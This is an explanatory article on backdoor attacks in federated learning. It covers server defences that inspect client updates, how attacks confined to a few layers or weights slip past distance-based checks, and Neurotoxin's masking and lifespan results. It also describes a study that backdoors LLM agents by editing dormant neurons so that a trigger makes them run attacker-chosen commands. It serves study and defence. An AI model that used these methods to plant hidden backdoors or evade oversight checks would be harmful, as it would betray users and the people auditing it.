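# Backdoor attacks on little-used layers and weights in federated learning

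## What is a backdoor attack on federated learning, and how does a server inspect updates?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without collecting the data in one place. In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) list several users of the method: Google, for next-word prediction on Android keyboards; the bank WeBank, for credit risk; and a group of more than ten pharmaceutical companies, for drug discovery. A coordinating computer, called the server, holds the shared, or global, model. The participants, called clients, train copies of it on their own data and send back only the resulting changes.

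The server therefore never sees what a client trained on or how. A dishonest client can exploit this to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern the attacker chose. The server does see the changes each client makes to the model, and many defences examine them. Attackers have responded by making their changes harder to tell from honest ones, and one family of attacks does this by altering only some of the model's layers or weights.

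### One round of training

The models discussed here are neural networks, which turn an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an answer through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds the products, and passes the results on. The image classifier in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) had 2.7 million weights, which is small by today's standards.

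Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors. The client runs a batch of examples through the network and measures the error as a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The client moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with the next batch.

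McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and set out the procedure on which later work builds. It runs in rounds:

1. The server picks some clients at random and sends them the current global model.
2. Each of them trains its copy on its own data, usually for several passes.
3. Each client subtracts the model it received from the model it ended up with. The difference is its update, and it goes to the server. (Sending the whole trained model comes to the same thing.)
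4. The server combines the updates and adds the result to the global model.

The server's method of combining updates is its aggregation rule. McMahan and colleagues used a weighted average, federated averaging or FedAvg, in which a client counts in proportion to the number of examples it holds:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $w_t$ is the global model in round $t$, $S_t$ is the set of participating clients, $\Delta_k$ is client $k$'s update, $n_k$ is the number of examples client $k$ has, and $n$ is the total number of examples for the round. Clients report their own $n_k$, and a malicious client can exaggerate it, so experiments on attacks commonly weight all clients' updates equally, as *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) does.

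An update is like an arrow with millions of coordinates, one per weight. It has a length (its norm) and a direction, and any two updates have a distance and an angle between them. Servers that inspect updates use these quantities or examine the coordinates one at a time.

### Backdoors and other kinds of poisoning

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a backdoored street-sign classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign has a special sticker on it, called the trigger. On ordinary images the model does as well as the best clean ones, so its owner has no reason to suspect it. To make such a model, the attacker adds the trigger to some training images, changes their labels to the class it wants, and trains the model on them alongside ordinary images.

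The trigger can be a feature already in the picture rather than one the attacker adds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made a model label green cars as birds, and in other runs cars with racing stripes, without altering the images when the model was used. In a word-prediction model, their trigger was the beginning of a sentence, so that after "pasta from Astoria is", the model suggested "delicious".

Other attackers only want to make the model worse. They may send random numbers or reverse the sign of their gradients, so that training stalls or goes in the wrong direction. Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, point out that a server can notice this fairly easily by testing the global model on held-out examples. A backdoored model ideally passes the same test, because it goes wrong only on inputs with the trigger,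 which the server does not know. Researchers designed several well-known aggregation rules to keep training on course despite sabotage. These rules may not stop a backdoor attacker, who also wants training to stay on course.

In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training examples; the client then trains as prescribed and sends the resulting update. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the training procedure or the update itself, which is possible because clients train on their own machines and nobody checks how. Cao and colleagues note that any data-poisoning attack also counts as model poisoning when judged by the update it produces. Attacks on selected layers or weights require control over the training procedure or the update, because ordinary training on doctored pictures would change weights throughout the network.

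### What the attacker can do

Papers in this field largely agree on the attacker's powers. *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses a typical threat model. The attacker controls fewer than half of the clients, but not the server or the honest clients. The malicious clients can coordinate, see the global model in each round, and alter their own data and weights. The limit is one half because many defences assume that most clients are honest, and have no basis for judging updates if they are not. The malicious share in the paper's experiments is much smaller. By default, ten of the 100 clients are malicious, and the server selects ten of the 100 in each round.

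Researchers agree less about what the attacker knows. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the attacker knows exactly how the server inspects updates. Cao and colleagues consider it typical for the attacker to know only the malicious clients' own data and updates, the loss function and the learning rate, but they test their defence against an attacker who also knows every honest update.

### Early attacks and why they stood out

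Under plain averaging, a lone attacker's difficulty is dilution. If ten clients count equally, a malicious update reaches the global model at a tenth of its size, and later honest rounds wear down what is left. Bagdasaryan and colleagues overcame this with model replacement, also known as the scaling attack. Let $G$ be the global model and $X$ the backdoored model that the attacker would like to see in its place. Late in training the honest updates largely cancel out, so the attacker can send

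$$\gamma\,(X - G)$$

with $\gamma$ large enough to undo the averaging. The server then divides by roughly the same factor and ends up with something close to $X$.

Their experiments used $\gamma = 100$. A single malicious client, selected for a single round, immediately raised the global model's accuracy on the backdoor to almost 100% without reducing its accuracy on the main task. Plain data poisoning failed under the same conditions. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, eight malicious clients were enough to reach 50% accuracy on the backdoor, while data poisoning needed 400.

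The drawback of scaling is that an update many times its natural length is easy to spot. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested this using handwritten digits from 3,383 people. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates had a length below 2. With 30 clients per round, the attacker had to multiply its update by about 30, so to stay under a ceiling of 3 it had to fit the whole backdoor into an update of length 0.1 before scaling. That ceiling stopped the attack and had almost no effect on the main task. Scaling also doesn't always help the attacker much. In *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), scaling by factors of five and ten raised the backdoor's success only slightly and lowered the model's accuracy.

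Bagdasaryan and colleagues expected servers to look for outliers, so when they introduced the attack they also proposed a variant, constrain-and-scale, in which the attacker's training penalises any departure from what the server classifies as normal. They reported that the resulting models evaded even detectors that compared the directions of updates.

Another early attack, the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), splits the trigger among several malicious clients (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020, *DBA*). Each client trains with only its piece, and the global model comes to respond to the whole trigger. *FL-CLEANER* (2025), for instance, tests DBA with a white square of 10 by 10 pixels, cut into four squares of 5 by 5. Splitting the trigger does not by itself make the updates small, and DBA also scales them up, according to *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023). *SoK* (2026),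 a review of distributed backdoors, finds the term "distributed backdoor attack" also applied to attacks in which the clients share one complete trigger and coordinate only their updates. Newer attacks are still often compared with the original DBA.

### How the server inspects updates

Update inspection is any test in which the server examines an update's values to decide whether to accept, reject or down-weight it. The server must be able to read individual updates, which it cannot do under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only their combination. The methods below examine each update as a whole or weight by weight. Methods that examine updates layer by layer came later.

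Norm clipping concerns length alone. The server sets a ceiling $M$ and shrinks every longer update to that length, leaving its direction as it was:

$$\Delta_k \;\rightarrow\; \frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1,\ \lVert\Delta_k\rVert / M)}$$

Sun and colleagues found that adding a little random noise after clipping weakened backdoors further. Clipping doesn't reject any updates, and an attacker who knows the limit $M$ can keep its update's norm below it.

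Multi-Krum selects updates by their distance from one another. Suppose that $n$ clients take part and the server expects at most $f$ malicious ones. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to the $n-f-2$ nearest other updates. It then averages the updates with the lowest totals and discards the rest. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single malicious client can control the result of any weighted average, and then introduced the original Krum, which keeps only the update with the lowest total. Krum ignores distant updates because, if all distances counted, some malicious clients could send extreme updates to shift the overall mean, and another could place its own update at that mean and have it selected.

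In FLAME, a defence by Nguyen and colleagues, the server first measures the angle between every pair of updates, looks for a cluster that holds more than half of the clients, and drops the updates outside it. It then clips the remaining updates to the median length for the round and adds random noise to the averaged model. Clustering removes updates that point in the wrong direction, as Nguyen and colleagues expect DBA's to do, and clipping limits the effect of scaled-up updates. The noise is meant to counter backdoored updates that resemble honest ones in both direction and length, which they concede no filter can be sure to catch.

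In FLTrust, the server compares each client's update with one it computes itself. The service provider collects a small clean dataset (fewer than 100 examples were enough in tests by Cao and colleagues), and the server computes an update from it in every round. Each client's update receives a trust score equal to the cosine of the angle between it and the server's update, with negative values set to zero. The server rescales all client updates to the length of its own and averages them, weighted by their scores. Because the comparison does not rely on other clients, FLTrust does not strictly need an honest majority, and Cao and colleagues report good results against accuracy-lowering attacks with up to 60% of clients malicious. However, the clean data must resemble the clients' data reasonably well.

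In the robust learning rate defense of Ozdayi and colleagues, the server counts how many updates would raise each weight and how many would lower it. If the difference between the two counts is below a threshold, the server moves the weight in the opposite direction to the average update. With ten clients and a threshold of four, the server applies the average after a seven-to-three split and reverses it after a six-to-four split. The reasoning is that a backdoor must move at least some weights in a direction the main task does not, and that a small group of malicious clients cannot reach the threshold on those weights alone.

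### Why differing data makes inspection harder

Each of these tests depends on some notion of what an honest update looks like, and honest updates resemble each other only as much as the clients' data do. Data is IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples are in effect random draws from the same pool. Federated data is usually non-IID. McMahan and colleagues treat this as a defining property of the setting, because what a phone holds depends on how its owner uses it. For example, the phone of someone who photographs mostly dogs will send an honest update that is unlike most others. A test strict enough to reject such updates discards honest work, while loosening it to accept them makes it easier for an attacker's update to pass.

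Bagdasaryan and colleagues considered inspection nearly unworkable because a server that wants to learn from unusual clients has to accept unusual updates. They also found that replacing the average with a median, which limits the influence of outliers, lowered a word-prediction model's accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% with no attacker present.

The mathematics points the same way. The original proof for Krum assumes that honest updates all come from one distribution. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, who supplied the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, drop that assumption, but what they bound is a ratio:

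$$\frac{\lVert \text{server's result} - \text{honest average} \rVert^2}{\text{average squared distance of honest updates from their average}}$$

If one of ten clients is malicious and the server averages nine updates, their formulas put the worst case of this ratio between 0.5 and about 2.6. Because it is a ratio, the permitted error grows with the spread of the honest updates. It also measures only distance, and a result close to the honest average can still contain a backdoor.

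Opinions differ on how much this matters in practice. Ozdayi and colleagues report that their voting scheme greatly reduced backdoors with little loss of accuracy on both IID and non-IID data, and Nguyen and colleagues designed FLAME to avoid strong assumptions about how the data is distributed. However, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 200 papers in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* and concluded that skewed data gives attackers more to exploit and undermines robust aggregation.

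### How researchers measure success

Main-task accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the global model classifies correctly. The backdoor success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that the model classifies as the attacker wants. An attacker needs a high backdoor success rate while keeping main-task accuracy about the same as it would be without the attack.

A low backdoor success rate is not evidence that a backdoor works. With ten classes, a model guessing at random picks the attacker's class about 10% of the time, so Zhuang and colleagues count any rate below 10% as a failed attack. Rates from different papers are also hard to compare because the tests differ. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested their green-car backdoor on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three photographs, while Ozdayi and colleagues added the trigger to every validation image of one class.

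Zhuang and colleagues also report how the inspection itself fared. The malicious acceptance rate is the share of malicious updates that the server lets through, and the benign acceptance rate is the same for honest ones. Their figures for older attacks on ResNet18, an image classifier, show what a newer attack has to beat:

| Defence and data | Malicious acceptance, plain data poisoning | Malicious acceptance, DBA | Benign acceptance, plain data poisoning |
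|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum, IID | 0.0% | 0.0% | 44.4% |
| Multi-Krum, non-IID | 3.0% | 0.5% | 44.1% |
| FLAME, IID | 0.2% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| FLAME, non-IID | 5.6% | 3.5% | 74.9% |

Both defences stop nearly all attacks, though they do slightly worse when data differs from client to client. Both also discard honest updates. Multi-Krum discards more than half of them, so rejection alone is weak evidence that a client is malicious.

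An update can pass inspection and still be too weak to implant the backdoor. Acceptance rates have no meaning for norm clipping and the robust learning rate, because these defenses exclude no client. For them, the backdoor success rate has to be read together with main-task accuracy.

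## Why might little-used layers or weights hide a backdoor?

The case for hiding a backdoor in little-used parts of a network has three premises:

1. Networks have capacity that ordinary data barely uses.
2. An attacker can change that capacity without changing how the model behaves on ordinary inputs.
3. Such changes therefore look harmless to a server that inspects updates.

There is good evidence that networks have spare capacity and that attackers can use it without disturbing ordinary behaviour. This does not mean that the server will fail to notice the attack, because an update can leave the model's accuracy on clean data unchanged and still be unlike any other client's update in that round.

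### Dormant neurons

The idea of spare capacity predates the federated attacks that rely on it. In 2017, Gu and colleagues found neurons in their backdoored street-sign classifier that activated only for images with the trigger. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, found the same in backdoored face and speech recognition systems. They concluded that the networks must have had "spare learning capacity" to learn the backdoor without losing their normal behaviour.

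Liu and colleagues call a neuron "dormant" when its output is zero. Exact zeros are common in the networks they studied because those networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero whenever the weighted sum of their inputs is negative.

If a backdoor occupies dormant neurons, a defender can try to remove it by deleting them. Liu and colleagues ran clean images or recordings through each model, measured the average output of every neuron in one late layer, and deleted neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. The first deletions had no effect, because neither clean nor triggered inputs used those neurons. Then the backdoor began to fail while accuracy held, and later accuracy fell too. The backdoors collapsed once 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone, while accuracy on clean inputs was still close to its original level. When the defender stopped at an accuracy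 loss of about 4%, the backdoor success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for street signs.

These networks clearly had spare capacity, but a backdoor does not have to use it. Liu and colleagues then designed an attack to withstand the deletions by putting clean and backdoor behaviour in the same neurons. In the face recognition model, this backdoor failed only after the deletions had reduced accuracy on clean inputs to below 23%. They suggest that a backdoor can work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate, or by depending on how strongly a neuron responds.

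The fine-pruning defence deletes dormant neurons, then briefly retrains the model on clean data. Retraining alone removed the face recognition backdoor, but the street sign backdoor still succeeded 92% of the time and the speech backdoor 44%. The proposed explanation is that gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only if some training example activates the neuron. Clean data does not activate dormant neurons, so retraining on it leaves their weights nearly unchanged. Deletion and retraining together reduced the success rates to 0% for face recognition, 29% for street signs and 2% for speech. Later attacks also got past this defence. In tests of *Marksman Backdoor* (2022), deleting dormant neurons reduced the model's accuracy more than the attack's success rate, however many neurons the defender deleted.

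Honest clients in federated learning also retrain the model on clean data every round, so a backdoor in neurons that their data never activates has a good chance of surviving. Relatedly, research on gradients has found that most of the length of the combined honest gradient lies in a very small number of coordinates, so a typical round hardly moves most of the weights. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) used this finding to make backdoors last longer after the attacker leaves. The finding helps explain why a backdoor might last, but it does not settle whether the server would notice the malicious change when it arrives.

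### Four meanings of "little used"

Researchers mean different things when they call part of a network unused. Liu and colleagues judge a neuron by its output. In *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2024) look for neurons whose weights change little over several rounds. They call these neurons redundant and infer that they have less to do with the main task. In *Deep Model Poisoning Attack on Federated Learning*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe a "redundant space" of neurons that training leaves unchanged, and in the same passage say that most neurons are close to zero.

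At least four properties are in play here:

- A neuron is rarely active if its output is near zero on most ordinary inputs.
- A weight is rarely updated if honest clients' training changes it little from round to round.
- A weight is small in magnitude if its value is near zero.
- A weight or neuron is unimportant to the loss if removing it barely changes the model's error on ordinary data.

One of these properties does imply others. If no ordinary input activates a ReLU neuron, its weights receive no gradient from ordinary data, and removing it does no harm on that data. The reverse inferences fail, as a made-up example with three weights shows. Suppose that several shops jointly train a model to predict delivery charges in euros, and that it has arrived at

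$$\text{charge} = 2 \times \text{parcels} + 0.01 \times \text{grams} + 5 \times \max(0,\ \text{floor} - 10)$$

The last term contains a ReLU neuron that outputs zero for anyone living on the tenth floor or below. In this example, all the shops' customers live on those floors, and the formula already fits every shop's data exactly. A typical order is one 1,000-gram parcel, and the charge is €12.

| Weight | Input or neuron active? | Updated? | Size | Contribution to a €12 charge |
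|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per parcel | Yes | No | Medium | €2 |
| 0.01 per gram | Yes | No | Smallest | €10 |
| 5 per floor above the tenth | No | No | Largest | Nothing |

Honest training no longer changes any of the three weights, because there is no error left to correct, but two of them are still necessary. The smallest weight accounts for most of the charge, and the largest contributes nothing. A part can also be active without being important. If the formula also added the number of parcels and then subtracted it again, those two terms would be active on every order but have no effect on the result.

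Suppose a malicious shop changes the surcharge from 5 to −6, so that a one-kilogram parcel to the twelfth floor costs 2 + 10 − 12 = 0 euros. Every existing customer still pays the right amount, so a server that tests the model on ordinary orders finds nothing wrong. But because ordinary orders don't use the neuron, every honest update contains a zero for that weight, which makes the −11 in the malicious update easy to see.

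### Accuracy and position are separate checks

Shi and colleagues want the server to be "unaware of the backdoor attack", for example by keeping the attack's effect on the model's normal function minimal. An attacker who scales up a model trained on one client's data can damage the global model's performance on other clients' data, especially when the data is non-IID. In Shi and colleagues' loan prediction task, an earlier attack lowered main-task accuracy by about 21.3%, while their attack on redundant neurons lowered it by about 4.3%. A server that monitors accuracy would be much less likely to notice the smaller drop.

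Norm clipping, Multi-Krum and FLAME don't measure accuracy, so that result doesn't show whether an attack would get past them. To show that, researchers have to run the attack against such rules, as Shi and colleagues also did for several, including Krum.

Zhou and colleagues assume that a server may test a submitted model on validation data and may also check whether the update is a statistical outlier. Their attacker trains on clean examples as well as poisoned ones to pass the accuracy test. It also adds a penalty for straying from the average honest update, which it estimates from the latest change in the global model, to pass the statistical test. The attacker would not need this penalty if choosing redundant neurons were enough to make an update look normal. Zhou and colleagues warn that even with the penalty, the malicious update is not guaranteed to end up close to the honest ones.

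### What a distance over the whole update misses

A better reason why an attack confined to a small part of the model might pass inspection is that many servers reduce an update to one number, such as its distance from other updates. This reason applies whether or not that part is little used. In *Phocas*, an early paper on the problem, Xie and Koyejo (2018) objected that aggregation rules based on Euclidean distance suffer from the curse of dimensionality, and proposed protecting each dimension separately.

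The squared distance between client $k$'s update and the mean update is a sum over all the weights:

$$\lVert \Delta_k - \bar{\Delta} \rVert^2 = \sum_j (\Delta_{k,j} - \bar{\Delta}_j)^2$$

An update's squared distance from the mean is a sum over layers, so an attacker can offset a large deviation in one layer with small deviations in others. Suppose each layer of an invented ten-layer network contributes 0.1 to an honest update's squared distance, for a total of 1.0. If poisoning one layer raises its contribution to 0.4, the attacker can keep the total at 1.0 by reducing the combined contribution of the other nine from 0.9 to 0.6.

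| Update | One chosen layer | Other nine layers | Total squared distance from the mean | Squared distance from a typical honest update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| All ten layers poisoned | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| One layer poisoned, mean copied elsewhere | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| One layer poisoned, the rest trained honestly | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The last column assumes that clients deviate from the mean in unrelated directions, so their squared distances add up. It is more relevant to Multi-Krum, which compares updates with each other. By either measure, the client that poisons one layer and copies the mean elsewhere looks more normal than an honest client, so Multi-Krum would rank its update higher. A server that checked only the poisoned layer would find a squared distance four times the usual value.

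A malicious client can only estimate the mean of the honest updates, because it has to send its own update without seeing the others from the same round. If it instead trains the other nine layers honestly, its update ends up somewhat further from the mean than a typical honest client's, at 1.3 against 1.0. Whether the server rejects it depends on how widely honest clients are spread. If non-IID data puts some honest clients at 0.5 and others at 2, a total of 1.3 doesn't stand out.

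This arithmetic holds whether the poisoned layer is little used or the busiest in the network. It doesn't show whether one layer at 0.4 is enough to plant a working backdoor. That depends on the layer, which is why Zhuang and colleagues search for the backdoor-critical ones.

The effect grows with the size of the model. Suppose, again for illustration, that honest updates vary independently on each of $d$ weights, with standard deviation $\sigma$. An honest client's squared distance from the mean is then about $d\sigma^2$, and it varies between clients by about $\sqrt{2d}\,\sigma^2$. In a model with ten weights, shifting one weight by a little over $2\sigma$ adds as much to the squared distance as this normal variation. With the 2.7 million weights of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image classifier, the variation is about $2{,}300\,\sigma^2$, so a client can shift one weight by about $48\sigma$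 before it adds that much, although any test of that weight alone would catch such a shift.

Checks that compare the angles of updates can miss small changes too. If an attacker adds a change one tenth as long as the update and at right angles to it, the update turns by less than six degrees.

*FedPerturb* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack meant to ruin the global model's accuracy, not to plant a backdoor. Malicious clients train honestly and then scale up a small set of values, under 0.5% of the total in ResNet18. The attack got past three defences with only 2% of clients malicious. Jin and colleagues chose these values because the model is especially sensitive to them, so the attack is hard to detect because it changes so few values, not because those values are little used.

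One measurement shows how uneven an update can be. Some layers of ResNet18 keep running averages of the signals that pass through them, and clients may send these along with the trained weights. An update from the first round had a length of around 400 with the running averages and around 20 without them. The trained weights therefore made up about 0.25% of the squared length, so a server that measures the length of the whole update learns very little about them.

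### The same shift on two weights

Distance also ignores how much honest clients vary on each weight. Suppose honest updates have a standard deviation of 0.001 on one weight, because ordinary training rarely changes it, and 0.1 on another. If a malicious client shifts either weight by 0.01 from the mean, the distance is the same, but the shift is 10 standard deviations on the first weight and only 0.1 on the second.

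Whichever weight the attacker picks, the change adds 0.0001 to the squared distance, so a server that measures only Euclidean distance cannot tell the two choices apart. But a rarely updated weight is about the worst place to hide from a server that examines weights one at a time, because the shift is ten standard deviations there and only a tenth of one on the busy weight.

*A Little Is Enough* (2019) describes an attack that computes how far malicious clients can change parameters without detection, even when all clients' data is IID, and stays within that range. If variation among honest clients sets the width of the range, the attacker has the least room on the weights that honest clients barely change.

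Rarely updated weights do give the attacker more time, because honest training does little to undo its changes. Suppose that ten clients count equally and the attacker wants to move the global weight by 0.01. Averaging divides its contribution by ten, so its shifts must add up to 0.1. On the busy weight, it can send that in a single round without exceeding one standard deviation, but later honest training may undo the change. On the rarely updated weight, it needs 100 rounds at one standard deviation each, but honest clients will hardly reverse its progress in the meantime. A patient attacker that takes part often could use this slower approach. An attacker that the server selects only occasionally has to make a larger and more visible change each time.

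### Microsoft's demonstration with dormant neurons

Some recent evidence that unused capacity can hold a backdoor comes from outside federated learning. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026), a paper from Microsoft, describes a method called Lazarus for planting a backdoor in a finished language model. The targeted models run as agents that carry out commands on a computer. Once the backdoor is planted, text chosen by the attacker makes the agent issue a command the attacker also chose. The attacker needs access to the model's stored weights but does not have to retrain the model.

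The researchers planted a backdoor in a model with eight billion parameters by editing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer. The model produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test cases that contained the trigger, and in none of those without it. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, was harder to backdoor, with a success rate of 83.7% in a comparable test. Its edited versions completed about 42% of a set of computer tasks, compared with 47% for the original, and did nearly as well as the original on competition mathematics.

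Zeng and colleagues call a neuron dormant if removing it barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary text. Looking for neurons with small outputs was not enough, because switching off groups chosen only that way changed predictions substantially more than switching off groups chosen by measured effect. In large language models, as in toy formulas, a component can evidently be "little used" in one sense but not in another.

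The paper also reports that an edit with little effect on ordinary tasks may still be detectable. A detector that examined only a suspect model's weights, with no clean copy for comparison, flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the clean ones. The test covered only 35 edited models and 31 clean ones, and all the edits came from Lazarus itself. Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* (2026), objected that catching experimental edits does not prove that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it.

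Comparing a model with its original weights is more dependable. Zeng and colleagues point out that legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas this kind of backdoor makes large changes to a few groups of weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires this comparison (*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026). But someone who downloads a model from the internet may not have a trustworthy original to compare it with.

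A federated server always has the previous global model for comparison, because it sent that model to the clients. Unless secure aggregation hides the individual updates, the server can see exactly which weights a client changed and by how much. Deciding which changes are suspicious is harder, because an honest client with unusual data may also make large changes to weights that all the other clients leave unchanged.

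## How do attacks on rarely updated weights work, and how long do their backdoors last?

Even after a malicious update gets past the server, later honest training tends to wear the backdoor away. Attacks on rarely updated weights began as a way to make backdoors last longer.

### Why backdoors fade

Zhang and colleagues' Neurotoxin paper explains why backdoors fade, using a case in which only one weight matters. Suppose the backdoored model differs from the global model in a single weight, which the attacker needs to keep at some positive value. The attacker sets the weight to that value and stops participating. Honest clients don't know about the backdoor and aren't trying to remove it. But if their own task also uses that weight, training on some of their data will eventually lower it. This could happen in any round, so the probability that the backdoor is still in place keeps falling.

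As a hypothetical example, if honest training had a 5% chance per round of undoing the attacker's change to a weight, the backdoor would have a 50% chance of lasting about 14 rounds. If the attacker instead chose a weight for which that chance was 1%, the backdoor would be equally likely to last about 69 rounds.

How long a backdoor lasts also depends on the honest clients' data, because only training on data related to the backdoor tends to erase it. Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors in image classifiers by an ordinary method, without selecting weights. The backdoor lasted 116 rounds after the attacker left on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 943 rounds on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They think it lasted longer on CIFAR-100 because each honest client has fewer images related to the backdoor, so its updates are less likely to erase it.

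### How Neurotoxin chooses weights

The attacker cannot see the next round's honest updates, but it can see the combined result of the last round. A malicious client running Neurotoxin proceeds as follows:

1. It works out how the last round changed the global model, and takes this as a forecast of where honest clients will make their largest changes next.
2. It ranks the weights by the size of that change and marks the top k%.
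3. It computes a gradient on its poisoned examples, sets the entries for the marked weights to zero, and takes a training step with the rest.
4. It keeps taking such steps until local training ends, then sends its update.

If $g_j$ is the malicious gradient for weight $j$, and $G_t$ and $G_{t-1}$ are the two latest global models, the client trains with

$$\tilde g_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \text{ is in the top } k\% \text{ of } |G_t - G_{t-1}| \\ g_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

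The attack differs from an ordinary backdoor attack only in setting those entries to zero (masking them), and Zhang and colleagues present it as a one-line addition to existing attacks. The forecast is rough because different clients will take part in the next round and, if the attacker took part in the last one, the change the attacker measures includes its own contribution. But the attacker only has to identify the few weights that account for most of the length of a typical honest update.

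Zhang and colleagues got their longest lifespans with small values of k, between 1 and 5, and used k = 1 when they plotted how stable the backdoor was. In a network of ten million weights, k = 1 rules out 100,000 of them and leaves the attacker free to change the other 9.9 million. Neurotoxin therefore avoids the busiest weights rather than confining the backdoor to a few dormant ones.

Descriptions of the attack often misstate which weights it changes, partly because the original paper is inconsistent. In one passage, the attacker projects its gradient onto the "bottom-k%" of coordinates, but the algorithm removes the top k%. Only the algorithm fits the experiments, in which k = 0 means the ordinary, unrestricted attack. *FedSurrogate* (2026), a paper on defences, also describes the attacker as perturbing only the bottom k%. With k = 1, that would mean changing 1% of the weights, whereas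 the algorithm lets the attacker change up to 99%.

### Neurotoxin's lifespans

Most of the experiments use a next-word prediction model trained on Reddit posts spread over 8,000 clients. The server picks ten clients per round, and during the attack one of the ten is malicious. The triggers are sentence openings about people of certain nationalities, people of certain skin colours, or roads in certain places, and the backdoored model completes them with something derogatory. A backdoor's lifespan is how many rounds its success rate stays above 50% after the attacker's last round. The baseline is the same attack without the mask, and the server clips the length of updates in both cases.

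After 40 malicious rounds, the unmasked backdoors lasted 11, 17 and 18 rounds for the three sets of triggers. Masking the busiest 5% of weights extended this to 67, 70 and 54 rounds. After 100 malicious rounds, the unmasked backdoors lasted 55, 108 and 159 rounds, and the masked ones lasted 235, 173 and 173. With the longer attack, masking gave a smaller relative gain for all three sets, and almost none for the third, which contained sentences about roads.

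Neurotoxin also helped more when the trigger was hard to plant. A backdoor with a three-word trigger lasted 78 rounds without Neurotoxin's mask and 123 with it. When Zhang and colleagues cut the trigger to a single common word, the ordinary backdoor lasted only 32 rounds after the attacker had spent 80 rounds planting it, while Neurotoxin's lasted 122. In a larger test, with 100 clients per round and one of them malicious for 150 rounds, the ordinary backdoor lasted 56 rounds and Neurotoxin's lasted 154. The attacker sent only one in 2,000 of the updates in that test.

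Neurotoxin helps less where ordinary backdoors already last. Its backdoors did not significantly outlast those of the ordinary attack in GPT-2, a larger language model, and lasted only slightly longer in film review classification, because both were already easy to backdoor. The gains were larger on images, where the lifespan rose from 116 rounds to 279 in one run and 405 in another on CIFAR-10, and from 943 to 1,723 on CIFAR-100.

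A server can shorten these lifespans without identifying the attacker. When Zhang and colleagues had the server add a little random noise to the model, the ordinary backdoor's lifespan fell from 17 rounds to 13. Neurotoxin's fell from 70 to 41, which was still about three times as long as the ordinary backdoor's. The proposed reason is that noise disturbs every weight equally. Honest training already disturbs some of the weights that hold an ordinary backdoor, so extra noise makes little difference to it. Noise does more damage to a backdoor in weights that honest training rarely changes, because the lack of disturbance was protecting it.

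### Why masking too much backfires

Although quiet weights help a backdoor last, masking too many busy ones shortened its lifespan in Zhang and colleagues' Reddit experiments. They varied k and used 80 malicious rounds each time. The table gives the lifespans in rounds.

| Share of weights masked | Nationality triggers | Skin-colour triggers | Road triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary attack) | 44 | 78 | 124 |
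| 1% | 131 | 120 | 302 |
| 3% | 122 | 187 | 292 |
| 5% | 197 | 123 | 235 |
| 15% | 132 | 22 | 51 |
| 25% | 49 | 4 | 24 |
| 35% | 40 | 1 | 11 |
| 45% | 6 | 1 | 16 |

For two of the three sets of triggers, masking 15% of the weights was already worse than masking none. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to masking making the backdoor harder to train. Each mask removes some of the weights through which the model could most easily learn the backdoor, and past some point this added difficulty outweighs the protection from honest updates.

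At 45%, the attacker could still change more than half the network, yet the backdoor disappeared almost as soon as the attacker left. Spare capacity alone is evidently not enough. In this model, learning the backdoor seems to depend on some of the same weights that ordinary training uses heavily, which counts against the idea that the least-updated weights are the best place for it.

The experiment is also the clearest evidence that the choice of weights matters, because the trigger, the data and the clipping stay the same while the mask changes. Backdoors last longer when the most heavily updated few per cent of weights are masked, but the experiment has no control that masks the same number of randomly chosen weights, so it can't show how much of the benefit comes from choosing those weights in particular.

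### Is the backdoor in a flatter place?

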